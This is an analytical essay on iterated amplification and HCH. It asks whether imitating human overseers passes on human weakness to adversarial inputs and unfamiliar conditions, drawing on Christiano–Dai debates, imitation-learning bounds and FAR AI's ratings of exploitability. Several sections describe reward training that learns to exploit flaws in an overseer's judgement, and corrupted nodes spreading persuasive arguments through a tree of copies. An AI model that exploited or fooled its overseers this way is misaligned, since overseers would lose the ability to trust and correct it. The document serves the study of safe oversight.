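# Does amplified human imitation inherit human weakness to adversarial inputs and unfamiliar conditions?

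## How human imitation is amplified, and what it would mean to inherit a weakness

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems to do work that no single person can do or check. A system first learns to imitate a person on small tasks. Many copies of it then work on a larger task under that person's direction, and a new system learns to reproduce the work of the whole group. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described the ideal behind the method in 2016 and later tested a version of it at OpenAI. Every stage depends on human judgement. People fall for tricks and judge badly in unfamiliar conditions, so a group of copies trained to imitate a person may share that person's weaknesses.

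### Why imitate a person, and why one copy is not enough

A machine learning system needs a training signal that measures how well it is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A computer program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph, but neither can provide the signal for setting economic policy or designing a city's transit system. Waiting to see how the transit system turned out would provide one, but each data point would take ten years.

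The usual substitute is a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to go along with what people want, such as user-reported satisfaction. Christiano and his co-authors worry that a system trained hard enough to maximise reported satisfaction might learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Imitation avoids some of this trouble because the system does what a sensible person would do instead of searching for the action that scores highest. If the imitation is good, its behaviour stays within the range of things people do. However, an imitation of one transit planner plans only about as well as that planner, though it can run faster and in many copies at once. Amplification combines those copies so that together they can do what one copy cannot.

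### One question in a small tree

Christiano calls the ideal version HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question with access to a machine, and the machine answers any question exactly as that person would with access to the same machine. This forms a tree of copies of the person, each of which can consult further copies. Each copy is called a node, and the person being copied is called the overseer.

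Christiano and colleagues use the example of a city choosing between two transit designs. The person at the root of the tree can't decide in an afternoon, so they ask which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. Each question goes to a copy. The copy with the cost question splits it into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The copy that receives "construction" looks up comparable projects and estimates how far this one differs from them, a job small enough to do directly. Each copy then returns its answer to whoever asked the question. Suppose the copy with the cost question concludes that design A is somewhat cheaper over thirty years, and the copy with the usefulness question concludes that design B serves the outer districts much better. The person at the root must then decide how much money better service in the outer districts is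 worth, with only a few short answers and without having seen the construction records or the passenger counts.

That last step is a value judgement, and similar ones occur wherever a node combines answers. Nobody has written down what makes a transit system good, so the standard is implicit in how the overseer splits questions and weighs answers. A lapse of judgement in combining answers can therefore distort the result even when all the facts they contain are right. Splitting a question also takes judgement. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) divides the defence of a computer network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways those attacks might interact. A person who forgot to ask about the interaction would get sound answers about the servers and the routers but could still draw the wrong conclusion.

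Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, defines imitative amplification as repeatedly training a model to imitate a human who has access to that model. HCH is the limit of this process, and no one can build it because that would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Hubinger hopes for safety because the limit contains only humans, whose conduct the designers can control. He grants that those humans might carry out a bad policy, by accident or on purpose.

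### The training loop

The 2018 paper gave a finite procedure. Call the human expert H and the learning agent X, and write Amplify(H, X) for H working with several copies of X. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H receives a question Q and asks a subquestion Q₁, to which X gives an answer A₁. After k such exchanges H gives a final answer A, and the system stores the transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
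2. A second model, H′, learns from the transcripts to predict what H does: which subquestions H asks and which final answer H gives.
3. H′ takes the place of H, and Amplify(H′, X) answers many more questions than a person would have time for.
4. X learns to give those answers directly, without the exchange of subquestions. This is distillation, the training of one faster model to reproduce the behaviour of the amplified group.

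The improved X then serves as the assistant, and the process repeats. X answers at random at first, so H is in effect working alone, and X learns only what H can answer unaided. Once X can handle those questions, H can use its help to answer slightly harder ones. If each round combines one person with two assistants, the first assistants are useless and every imitation is perfect, then in theory the agent stands for 2ⁿ − 1 people after n rounds, which is more than a thousand after ten. The finished agent does not retain this tree of people and may reach its answers by quite different means.

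Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems. In one, the agent had to work out where an item ends up after up to 64 applications of the same shuffle. The decomposition split 2k shuffles into k shuffles followed by k more. Amplification learned the tasks almost as quickly as ordinary training on the right answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the source of decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. But that source was a hand-written program rather than a person, because, as OpenAI explained at the time, using a person would have introduced complications. So the experiments show that the loop can work without an outside measure of success, but they give no evidence about human weakness. They do show errors passing between levels. X was always a little less accurate than the group it learned from, and the group was a little less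 accurate on deeper questions than X was on questions one level down, because each right answer depends on several right answers from the level below.

### Imitation and reward

Distillation can work in two ways, and the difference matters for manipulation. In training by imitation, the model learns to give the answer that the group gave. In training by approval or reward, the model proposes an answer, the group grades it, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) describes the reward version, in which each update moves the model along R(a) × ∇ log p(a), in slightly simplified notation. Here p(a) is the probability that the model gives answer a, and R(a) is the group's reply when asked how good that answer is. Plain imitation has no R and raises the probability of whatever the group answered.

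Wei Dai, who has argued that many AI safety problems have counterparts in people, commented under the post that if the graders in R have any exploitable flaw, long training will eventually try an answer that exploits it and then reinforce that answer. The training process would in effect be searching for ways to fool the judge. William_S agreed but thought imitation had the same problem, because the imitated human might look through a great many candidate answers and keep the one that seemed best. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, objected that the scheme in the post was really reward training under the name of imitation. He had a point about the label, but the worry remains, because a model that faithfully imitates a person searching through answers will do the same search.

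Christiano's own plan combined imitation with rewards for behaviour that the amplified overseer approves of. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary that he endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, lists the belief that the plan uses imitation alone as a common misconception. Imitation gives each new agent its starting point, and most of the assurance is supposed to come from the rewards and from auditing the agent's reasons. An argument about imitated people therefore covers only part of the plan, but the problem also affects the rest because the overseer is built from the same people.

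### Adversarial inputs and distributional shift

A corrupting input is one that makes a node behave badly or stop cooperating. Christiano calls it an "attack", whether someone intended it or it arose by chance. An adversarial input is a corrupting input that someone, or some optimisation process, found by search or design. The standard machine example is a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly until an attacker alters the pixels, by amounts too small for a person to notice, in whatever direction most favours a wrong label. A human example is a begging letter whose wording a fraudster chose by sending out a thousand versions and keeping the one that brought in the most money.

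Distributional shift is a difference between the conditions in which judgement was formed or trained and those in which it is used. It can occur without an adversary, and it does so in the training loop itself. The model H′ learns how the human responds to answers from X, but X keeps changing, so H′ soon faces answers unlike those it learned from, and Christiano and colleagues had to keep retraining it. Human judgement can fail in the same way, as when a Parisian in London looks left before stepping off a kerb, out of a habit that works in Paris, and misses the traffic coming from the right.

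A person inside the tree would have limited time to answer part of a question, perhaps without knowing its purpose, and would rely on notes from copies of themselves. Hardly anyone has formed their judgement under such conditions.

### Inherited, added and shared failures

A copy's failure is inherited if the person would have failed in the same way. For example, if the begging letter fools the overseer, it also fools a faithful imitation of the overseer. An added failure comes from imperfect learning, and the person would not have made it. A string of nonsense characters that a human reader would ignore might still cause errors in a neural network trained to predict that reader. The distinction matters because better imitation removes added failures but reproduces inherited ones more exactly.

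Added failures may well be the more pressing kind in practice. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, expects learned helper systems to be exploitable and predicts that most alignment proposals will fail if the main system exploits its helpers. It includes imitative amplification among the proposals at risk, and rates the main system's ability to exploit the helper there as high. This forecast is based on the general record of machine learning, as nobody had a working tree to attack.

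A shared failure affects every copy given the same input, and it may be inherited or added. Suppose that each copy answers correctly 80% of the time, a figure the FAQ uses for illustration. If the errors are independent, a majority vote of three copies is wrong 10.4% of the time, and a vote of five is wrong 5.8% of the time. Christiano calls the general idea reliability amplification. If the errors instead come from misleading questions that every copy gets wrong, the vote is wrong 20% of the time, however many copies vote.

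Real errors lie between these extremes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared the mistakes of human raters and two language models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, on safety-related judgement tasks. On a correlation scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on the same items, the two models' errors correlated at 0.60 with each other, while the correlation between a model's errors and humans' was 0.41. Some of that overlap must come from questions that are hard for everyone. Still, if models from different companies err together this often, we should expect copies of a single model to do so at least as often.

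### Whose weakness, and compared with what

Christiano distinguishes two human roles in these schemes. The overseer supplies the behaviour from which the system learns to reason helpfully, and the user is the person whose wishes the finished system is meant to serve. He pictures the overseer as something like an engineer at Google and the user as someone visiting the company's website. The question of inheritance concerns the overseer, whom developers can select, train and shelter. They can't do the same with users, who can also be manipulated, and an assistant might erode users' values even if each of its nodes reasons impeccably.

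A tree of copies of an overseer may have the same weakness as one overseer working alone, or a greater or smaller one. The tree has more places where something can go wrong, and a bad answer in one of them may mislead others, but its nodes can also check one another and divide a dangerous input into pieces. Weakness needs two measures here. The first is how often the system fails on ordinary questions, which reliability amplification is meant to reduce. The second is how much search it takes to find an input that makes the system fail, which what Christiano calls security amplification is meant to increase. A tree could fail less often on ordinary questions without making such inputs any harder to find.

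### Present-day descendants

Laboratories now pursue the original aim under the names "amplified oversight" and "scalable oversight", using AI to help a human judge assess more than they could alone. Shi and colleagues count iterated amplification among the proposed mechanisms, but Google DeepMind's amplified oversight team works mostly on debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge (Shah and Farquhar, 2026, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*). The helpers in such work are general-purpose models, whereas in HCH they would be copies of the judge. Human weakness remains a problem. Shi and colleagues found that, on questions Sonnet had got wrong, panels of three raters who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right 20.6% of the time, against 36.7% for panels without help, though the comparison was observational.

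Some later systems also use a tree of calls. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab let a model write code that cuts a long document into pieces and calls a language model on each. On a test that requires comparing pairs of entries throughout a document, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100, and the recursive version, with up to three levels of calls, scored 76. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) is closer to HCH in form, because each call pauses the parent while the same model works on the child's question and returns the answer. These systems split tasks while they run, whereas the 2018 method discarded the tree after training. They are designed to handle long inputs and long chains of reasoning, and no node stands for a particular person. A bad answer from a sub-call can still mislead the call above it, but these systems have no overseer from whom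 they could have inherited the failure.

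## The argument that a copy fails where the person fails

Most of the case for expecting inherited weakness comes from exchanges between Paul Christiano and Wei Dai that began in 2016. It has four premises:

1. People judge sensibly only within a limited range of inputs.
2. A faithful copy of a person goes wrong on the same inputs as the person.
3. An unfaithful copy goes wrong on further inputs of its own.
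4. A system built from such copies will meet inputs of both kinds.

If all four hold, some copies in the tree will fail, and no improvement in the imitation will prevent this. The argument is about single copies, so it leaves open whether combining them helps or hurts.

### How far sensible judgement extends

In 2018 Dai defended the claim about people by comparing them to machine learning systems. These systems tend to do well on inputs that resemble their training data and often do badly on others, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. One can regard a person as a machine intelligence that evolution assembled, with little foresight, from many learned modules. Those modules have had little practice at anything but ordinary human life.

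In his example, you are playing a computer game on a very powerful machine and discover that it has accidentally evolved a species of seemingly sentient creatures. May you shut the game down? Does it help to save its state first, even if you never plan to resume it? What if you can't save the game but could recreate the same creatures from a random seed, or if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game around the galaxy, or in a second copy on the same machine? People acquired their strong feelings about killing in a world where death is permanent and nobody has a duplicate. Leaving the game on isn't a safe choice either, because if shutting it down is harmless, you are wasting resources that could do a great deal of good elsewhere.

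Dai offered this example to a commenter who thought that gut feeling was the safeguard and reflection the danger. The commenter said that a grand theory of society may call for killing a whole class of people, and that gut feeling would reject this. Dai replied that gut feeling is shaped by too narrow a set of cases. Theory did not do obviously better in the discussion. Another commenter tried to answer the questions with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that the crime is irreversibly destroying a unique store of knowledge and experience, because the rest of society loses it. By that principle, you may stop the game if you save it and might resume it, and identical copies are expendable. Dai then imagined two computers cut off from each other, with one creature living in each, and a button that lets one creature blow up the other's computer for a small reward. The creature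 never had access to its neighbour's knowledge, so by the principle it loses nothing by pressing the button. The commenter answered that he had never claimed the principle would work in every imaginable case. Dai was claiming roughly that human judgement in general has the same limitation.

Rohin Shah thought the parallel between people and machine learning was weaker than it seems, because people can reason explicitly and have some sense of what they know. They should therefore be able to notice when they face something strange. He expected people's quick value judgements to be badly wrong outside their current surroundings. But people have used explicit reasoning to move into environments very unlike the one they evolved in, while an image classifier can fail on a picture almost identical to its training pictures.

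Dai granted that explicit reasoning might eventually reach the right answer, given enough time and friendly people to talk to, though perhaps only for a small fraction of people. Until then it can be wrong very often. He suggested that the equivalent of a doctored photograph, for reasoning, is an extremely persuasive but wrong argument. Intuition and reasoning check each other, and we feel confused when they disagree. But both can err in the same direction, as when people reason towards what they want to believe, or we can be so confident in one that we override the other. Even someone who notices the confusion may not know what is safe to do. Dai thought this check was often good enough to stop people from exploiting one another, with Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible exceptions, but he doubted that it would hold against a more powerful search. Shah agreed on balance, though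 he still found the case less clear than that of classifiers. How easily people are misled is a question for experiment, but the check Shah relies on needs time and context, and a node in a tree has little of either.

Christiano asked what the analogy added to the fact that people behave badly on some inputs, judged by what they would endorse on reflection. He didn't think many people disputed that fact, and he thought the details of the problem and the available remedies differed from those in machine learning security. Dai answered that the analogy had changed his estimate of how much bad behaviour there is. He used to think of human failures as like software bugs, which show up in rare edge cases of a sound program. He now thought that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs, surrounded by inputs on which they behave badly.

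Designers can hope to find and patch bugs, but if human judgement is sensible only within a limited range of inputs, they have to know where that range ends and keep the inputs inside it. Neither picture settles how dangerous a given scheme is, because that depends on how much search it takes to get from an ordinary input to a bad one, and the analogy with machine learning provides no figure for this.

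A third commenter asked how a person's values can be mistaken if they are themselves the standard of right and wrong. Dai replied that outside the small region our value judgements probably behave more or less at random, and that it doesn't seem right to treat random behaviour as what someone really wants. The argument needs some standard for what counts as a mistake. A reasonable one is that an input corrupts the overseer if it leads them to do something they would disown given more time and information.

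### What a faithful copy takes over

In October 2016, Christiano wrote that any particular implementation of human judgement will behave surprisingly badly on many inputs, whether because of trickery, threats, bugs in the interface through which the person answers, or something weirder. He drew this lesson from computer security, where complicated systems typically have many holes on both the human side and the machine side. He argued that an agent that learns to imitate people, or to earn their approval, seems to inherit the flaw, because whatever makes a person behave badly would also make a competent imitation of that person behave badly.

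As a matter of logic there is little here to dispute. Write p(x) for the probability that the overseer behaves badly on input x, and q(x) for the probability that the copy does. Suppose that on this input the two never differ by more than δ in the probability they give to any set of responses. Then

q(x) ≥ p(x) − δ.

Suppose a begging letter persuades the overseer to send money 90% of the time. If the copy's probability of sending money in response to that letter is within 0.02 of the overseer's, then the copy sends money at least 88% of the time.

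But training makes the copy accurate only on average over the training inputs, so it may still be inaccurate on that letter. If such letters make up one in a million of those inputs, the copy can respond to them in any way and add at most a millionth to its average error. Whether it inherits the weakness then depends on how it generalises. A broad disposition such as a weakness for flattery affects thousands of ordinary answers, and a copy that predicts those answers well has very probably picked it up. A quirk that one odd phrase triggers in one particular person may leave no trace in the data, so the copy may lack the quirk or react to the phrase in some new way. We should therefore be most confident that the copy inherits general human weaknesses, which an attacker can also exploit without knowing whom the copy imitates.

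Copying may even make an inherited weakness easier to exploit. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* raises the possibility that people have adversarial examples too, but that these are harder to find because experiments on humans are expensive and the brain is, for now, a black box. A digital copy removes both obstacles. An attacker who can query the copy can try a million versions of the begging letter, each on a fresh copy that remembers none of the earlier attempts, whereas the overseer would be suspicious by the third. An attacker who also has the copy's internal weights can calculate which change of wording would influence it most. Even if the person and the copy have exactly the same corrupting inputs, finding one takes far less effort against the copy.

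### Errors that imitation adds

No trained copy is perfect, and *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical result on the consequences. Learning theory usually assumes that training and test examples come independently from the same source. This assumption fails for an imitator that takes a series of actions, because each action affects what it sees next. A small error can therefore lead it into situations it wasn't trained on, where it makes more errors.

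Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result precisely. A task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. J(π*) is the expert's expected total cost and J(π) the learner's. In the situations that the expert meets, the learner departs from the expert's action with average probability ε. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

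Over T steps along the expert's path, we expect the learner to slip Tε times, so the chance of any slip is at most Tε. After a slip, the learner may reach a situation the expert never encountered. In the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong, for a loss of at most T. Multiplying the two bounds gives an expected loss from slips of at most T²ε.

If a copy matches the person 99.9% of the time over a task of 100 steps (T = 100, ε = 0.001), the bound allows up to 10 extra mistakes. If one mistake never led to others, we would expect Tε, or 0.1. The bound becomes uninformative only when Tε reaches 1, here at 1,000 steps, because it then permits a mistake at every step. It is also fairly close to what can happen. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example, due to Kääriäinen, in which an exact formula gives about 4.7 mistakes for these numbers.

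In a tree, a step might be a word in a node's answer or a subquestion the node asks its assistants. A node that asks one odd subquestion gets an odd answer, and must continue from a transcript unlike any the overseer produced.

Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again on all the data collected so far. If ε is now the error rate in the learner's own situations, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, then the extra cost is at most uTε. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small. With u = 3, the copy in the example makes at most 0.3 extra mistakes. If mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, in which case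 DAgger gives no improvement.

Christiano and colleagues applied a remedy of this kind when they kept retraining the model that stood in for the human on fresh transcripts. This retraining prepares a copy for situations that it or its assistants bring about. It protects much less against an input that an attacker has prepared in private, because the expert never gets to comment on that input.

#### What later theory changed

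*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if the learner can query the expert during training and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) identifies assumptions under which the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy does not grow with the length of the task. The learner minimises logarithmic loss, the standard measure in training language models, which is higher the less probability the learner gave to the expert's action. Added up over a task, this loss depends on the probability of the whole sequence of actions, so a learner with a low loss has come close to the expert's complete performances rather than just getting most single steps right. The result assumes that some model in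 the available class behaves exactly like the expert, that the same model acts at every step, and that the total reward for a task stays within a fixed range. If the possible reward grows with length and the expert is consistent, the learner's shortfall in reward relative to the expert grows linearly. If the expert varies at random, as people do, the shortfall can still grow quadratically unless mistakes are recoverable. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the shortfall did not increase with the length of the task. Tests on text generation gave largely the same result, though less clearly.

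The assumption that amplification makes hardest to defend is that some available model behaves exactly like the expert. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when this assumption fails. It measures the gap between a model and its target by the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities the two give to whole sequences and is zero when these are identical. In some cases the best available model has a gap of only ε², but ordinary training to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) produces a model with a gap on the order of ε²H, where H is the length of the sequence. If the best gap is 0.0001 and an answer runs to 1,000 tokens, the trained model's gap may be around 0.1. Any training objective that adds up losses token by token has this weakness in the worst case. Other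 methods avoid it in principle, but Rohatgi and colleagues proved, on a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient algorithm can fully avoid it even for a simple class of models.

One of their examples of a model that cannot represent its target is a weaker student distilled from a powerful teacher. Every round of amplification includes such a step, since one model must match a whole group. Dai made the same point informally, arguing that the model's capacity is bound to run out if the rounds continue.

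A chess student who copies a grandmaster as closely as possible will sacrifice the queen where the grandmaster would, and then be unable to find the follow-up. The student would lose fewer games by playing duller moves that they understand. Christiano's argument against pure mimicry is mainly about an agent in the same position, trying to imitate an amplified group that is more capable than it is.

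Errors can grow even faster outside language, where actions may vary continuously, like the forces at a robot's joints. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that errors in such settings can grow exponentially with the length of the task if the learned behaviour is smooth and close to deterministic, even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves. With discrete actions, errors grow at most polynomially. Nodes that exchange written questions and answers take discrete actions, so the exponential result doesn't apply to them directly.

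#### Whether training for imitation yields imitation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a more basic objection. He thinks a system trained to match human behaviour will mostly match it but will also be full of "squiggles", his term for inputs that look like typical training data yet break the behaviour the designers intended, as doctored photographs do with classifiers. He does not expect a realistic increase in computing power to remove them. He also expects a powerful system to encounter them, because any output that achieves a difficult goal is unusual compared with a random one, and so may be unusual in other ways too.

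Christiano replied that designers would train the system on the odd inputs it generates and keep doing so as those inputs change. He hopes for a model that never fails irrecoverably, and he said it need not match human behaviour exactly, so it can keep a wide margin from such failures. On doctored photographs, he guessed that classifying every variant of a picture correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them, and that with enough of both the problem would probably go away.

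The two men disagree more about whether designers can make rare errors harmless than about whether a small error rate will persist. Christiano himself named the hard case, a model that fails very rarely but, when it does, dismantles the mechanism meant to correct it.

The record up to 2023 supports Yudkowsky on the persistence of errors. FAR AI knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Its researchers had attacked KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player, by training an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. The researchers had chosen Go because they expected Go programs, which are designed to resist an opponent, to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo does not imitate a person, so the result does not measure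 how often a copied overseer would fail, but it does show that a system can be superhuman on average and still have failures that take relatively little computing power to find.

### Where corrupting inputs come from

A weakness does no harm until some input triggers it. Such inputs can come from an attacker, from chance, from questions generated within the tree, or from a learner whose reward depends on pleasing the overseer. These sources differ mainly in how hard a person or process is searching for the weakness.

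A system in public use reads what strangers write, and some of them will try to manipulate it. In 2016 Dai hoped that safe AI would not have to withstand adversarial inputs. Christiano thought it would have to, but he also thought that a clever enough attacker could always get in, if only by breaking into the building. He would therefore be content with a system that resists attackers no smarter than the best AI that available computing power could produce. Ordinary security holes troubled him because an attacker doesn't have to be much smarter than the defender to exploit them.

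Dai doubted that this limit made the task any easier. He knew of two ways to secure a system: proving it secure and finding its holes before the attacker does. It seems very hard to define "no smarter than the best AI" formally enough to use in a proof. And people cannot expect to find every hole that something slightly smarter than them would find.

With enough questions, a corrupting one can turn up by chance, without any intelligence selecting it. Suppose that one question in a million corrupts whoever answers it. A person who answers fifty questions a day would meet one about every 55 years. After twenty rounds of the idealised training loop, the agent stands for a tree of slightly over a million people. If each of them answers one question, the chance that at least one meets a corrupting question in a single use of the tree is about 65%.

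The tree also produces strange inputs itself. Its nodes receive fragments of problems and summaries of summaries, and they may have to assess plans that no human would have thought of. If someone asks the tree whether to run a new kind of simulation, some node will have to consider Dai's questions about the creatures in the game.

As William_S pointed out, nodes can search too. In the transit example, a node could ask for ten thousand drafts of the case for design A and keep the one that a copy of the overseer finds most convincing. Like the fraudster with the begging letters, the node would end up with a draft selected for its effect on the overseer's judgement, even though nobody in the tree means any harm. Christiano doesn't think designers can simply forbid this, because searching through many options and keeping the one that scores best is a good way to solve problems, and he expects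 that a system will need to be able to do it to compete with others.

When a learner's reward depends on the overseer's approval, training also searches for the overseer's mistakes, as Dai warned, because it reinforces whatever happens to fool the overseer. He stressed that this can happen without any intent to deceive, since a line of thought about an unrelated topic can trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. In that case, an overseer who inspects the learner for hostile plans will find none.

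Hubinger accepted that the concern was real and offered a partial answer. Training changes a model slowly and continuously, so an amplified earlier version of the model could inspect the sequence of changes, spot an exploit as it develops, and restart training from a point before it. The overseer wouldn't have to be certain, since doubt about whether a model is acceptable is reason enough to retrain it. Dai was less sure that training would always be slow. People sometimes see where a process is heading and jump straight to the end, so an algorithm that does the same must be possible.

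### How much search imitation and reward involve

Training by reward can make a system exploit a flawed judge far more often than imitation would. Suppose that, one time in a million, a person would answer some question with a worthless answer that gets top marks by exploiting a flaw in the judge. A faithful imitator gives that answer equally often. If someone draws 1,000 answers from the imitator and keeps the one with the highest mark, the worthless answer wins about 0.1% of the time. With a million draws, it wins 63% of the time. Training by reward has no fixed number of draws. Once the worthless answer turns up, training makes it more likely, and with enough further training the system almost always gives it.

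Imitation exerts less pressure because it doesn't reward the model for giving the answer the judge would like best. The model picks up a flaw in the person's judgement about as often as it appeared in the data, and training doesn't search for such flaws.

Christiano suggested that designers could limit the pressure of reward by keeping the trained system close to an imitation. In one version, quantilisation, the system picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of the answers an imitator would give. If the fraction is 1%, no answer becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under imitation, so a worthless answer that the imitator would give once in a million times appears at most once in 10,000. The same limit applies to brilliant answers, and Dai worried that such a system would lose out to rivals that search without restraint. Christiano called these solutions tricky, though perhaps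 helpful, and thought designers would have to remove the flaws in the judge anyway, because the people inside the tree also search.

Dai argued that an overseer's search is less dangerous than the search in reward training. An overseer knows the situation at hand, so they can decide how many options to consider and avoid generating ones that might mislead their own judgement. The search in reward training is less informed, and a designer fixes its safety limits in advance for every situation. On this view, a faithful copy of a cautious person would be cautious too.

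In 2023, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* put judgements of this kind into a table. For each approach, it estimates how able the main system being trained would be to exploit a helper system that assists in training or checking it, and how much incentive the main system would have to do so. FAR AI describes the ratings as subjective, and they are not based on measurements.

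| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from a learned model of human preferences | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Under reward training, the ratings are high because exploiting the helper is part of what the main system's objective favours. Under plain imitation, the closest thing to gaming the signal is overfitting the demonstrations, which FAR AI considers relatively benign. In imitative amplification, the helper has little incentive to ask its copies questions that would make them fail, but its ability to do so is high because it may be good at identifying its own weaknesses. A corrupted answer in one part of the tree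 could also "infect" the rest.

The low rating for incentive is plausible, but a node with no motive to seek out corrupting questions may still come across them by accident. It can avoid them only if it can recognise them. If Dai is right that the region of sensible judgement is hard to define, neither the overseer nor a copy of the overseer can recognise them reliably.

The favourable ratings also apply only to schemes that rely on imitation. Christiano's plan adds rewards from the amplified overseer, which introduces the pressure that FAR AI rates as high. Hubinger was more sceptical than Christiano about giving up pure imitation for the answers. He preferred that the model learn its answers by imitation, with a separate signal to make its reasoning transparent to the overseer. Dai was much more optimistic about that arrangement, because only the transparency signal could then be gamed.

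### How well the premises stand up

Everyone in these exchanges agrees that some inputs corrupt people. A copy that responds to those inputs as a person would is corrupted by them too, almost by definition, but it is uncertain whether training produces a copy that faithful. The copy will almost certainly also have failures that the person doesn't, at least if it resembles the systems built so far. It is less certain how fast these added failures accumulate over a long task. Theorists have shown that the growth is mild under some conditions, but those conditions are hard to meet when a single model must reproduce the work of a group.

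A widely used tree would also almost certainly meet some corrupting inputs, simply because it would process so many. The disputes are about how small the region of sensible judgement is and how hard the scheme searches beyond it. Someone who thinks the region is large, and who trains by imitation alone, can accept all four premises and still expect failures to be rare. Someone who shares Dai's view of people and trains by reward should expect the training to find those failures. In both cases, one copy's failure doesn't necessarily make the whole tree fail, since that depends on what the other copies do with its answer.

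## How one corrupted node could affect the rest of the tree

Nodes in a tree influence one another only through text. A corrupted node can affect others through the questions it asks, the answers it returns, and documents that other nodes pass along without reading. The amount of harm depends on what the receiving nodes do with the text.

### Questions, answers and unread documents

Suppose that, for the city choosing between two transit designs, the copy estimating construction costs reads an argument in a contractor's report so persuasive that the copy stops trying to help the city and starts trying to get design A built. It can now ask the copies below it loaded questions, or corrupt them too by including the argument in each question. If every node has ten children and the tree goes three levels further down, 1,110 copies are at risk.

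Losing the copies below a corrupted node does limited harm, because in a strict tree they report only to that node. Questions are more dangerous when a sound node sends them. The copy above the corrupted node, still honest, might forward the contractor's report to all ten of its children without noticing the argument on page forty. All ten then fail together, and the honest copy gets back ten answers in favour of design A that seem to confirm one another.

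The person at the root sees only answers, so a corrupted copy can affect the final result only through what is passed up the tree. Sometimes the copy reports a false figure. Its parent stays honest and adds the figure to others, which tends to dilute the error. If the construction estimate is 10% too low and the rest are right, the total is less than 10% too low. But the copy may instead send up the argument that corrupted it. A parent who finds the argument convincing has the same reason to pass it on, and it reaches the next level undiluted. One participant in the debates about HCH imagined a node far down the tree that ignores its task and replies that whoever asked the original question urgently needs to know something else.

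Keeping answers short makes it harder, but not impossible, for a corrupted node to corrupt its parent. In an essay on questions that could turn parts of HCH against its users, a doctoral student in philosophy thought a 280-character message much less likely than a book to convert anyone to a new worldview. A commenter replied that the first 280 characters only have to make the parent ask a follow-up question, because the answer to that can continue the argument. The commenter agreed that converting someone this way would still be difficult.

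Siblings in a strict tree can't write to each other, but a parent can carry text between them. A node that receives a thirty-page report from one child might pass it unread to another child for a summary. If the report contains the corrupting argument, it corrupts the second child but not the parent, which hasn't read it. Low-bandwidth oversight lets each node see only inputs from a small, checkable set. It relies on this kind of forwarding, so it must also limit what the recipient sees.

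In a trained system, corruption can also spread through the training loop. If the model distilled from the group learns an answer that a corrupted node has spoiled, every node that consults the model in the next round may get that answer.

### A rough numerical model

The calculation below is the author's own arithmetic, with invented numbers, and describes no real system. It follows the upward route alone.

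A tree with six levels below the root and ten children per node has 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 nodes. If each node fails independently with probability ε = 0.000001, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − ε)^1,111,111, or about 67%.

Now suppose that a bad answer misleads the parent with probability q, and that a misled parent gives a bad answer in turn. A failure i levels below the root has to mislead i nodes in succession to reach the top, which happens with probability qⁱ. There are 10ⁱ nodes at that level, each failing with probability ε. The expected number of failures that reach the root is therefore

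ε × [1 + 10q + (10q)² + … + (10q)⁶].

| Chance q that a bad answer misleads the parent | Expected failures reaching the root, six levels | The same, ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 11,111 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0.000007 | 0.000011 |
| 0.05 | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |

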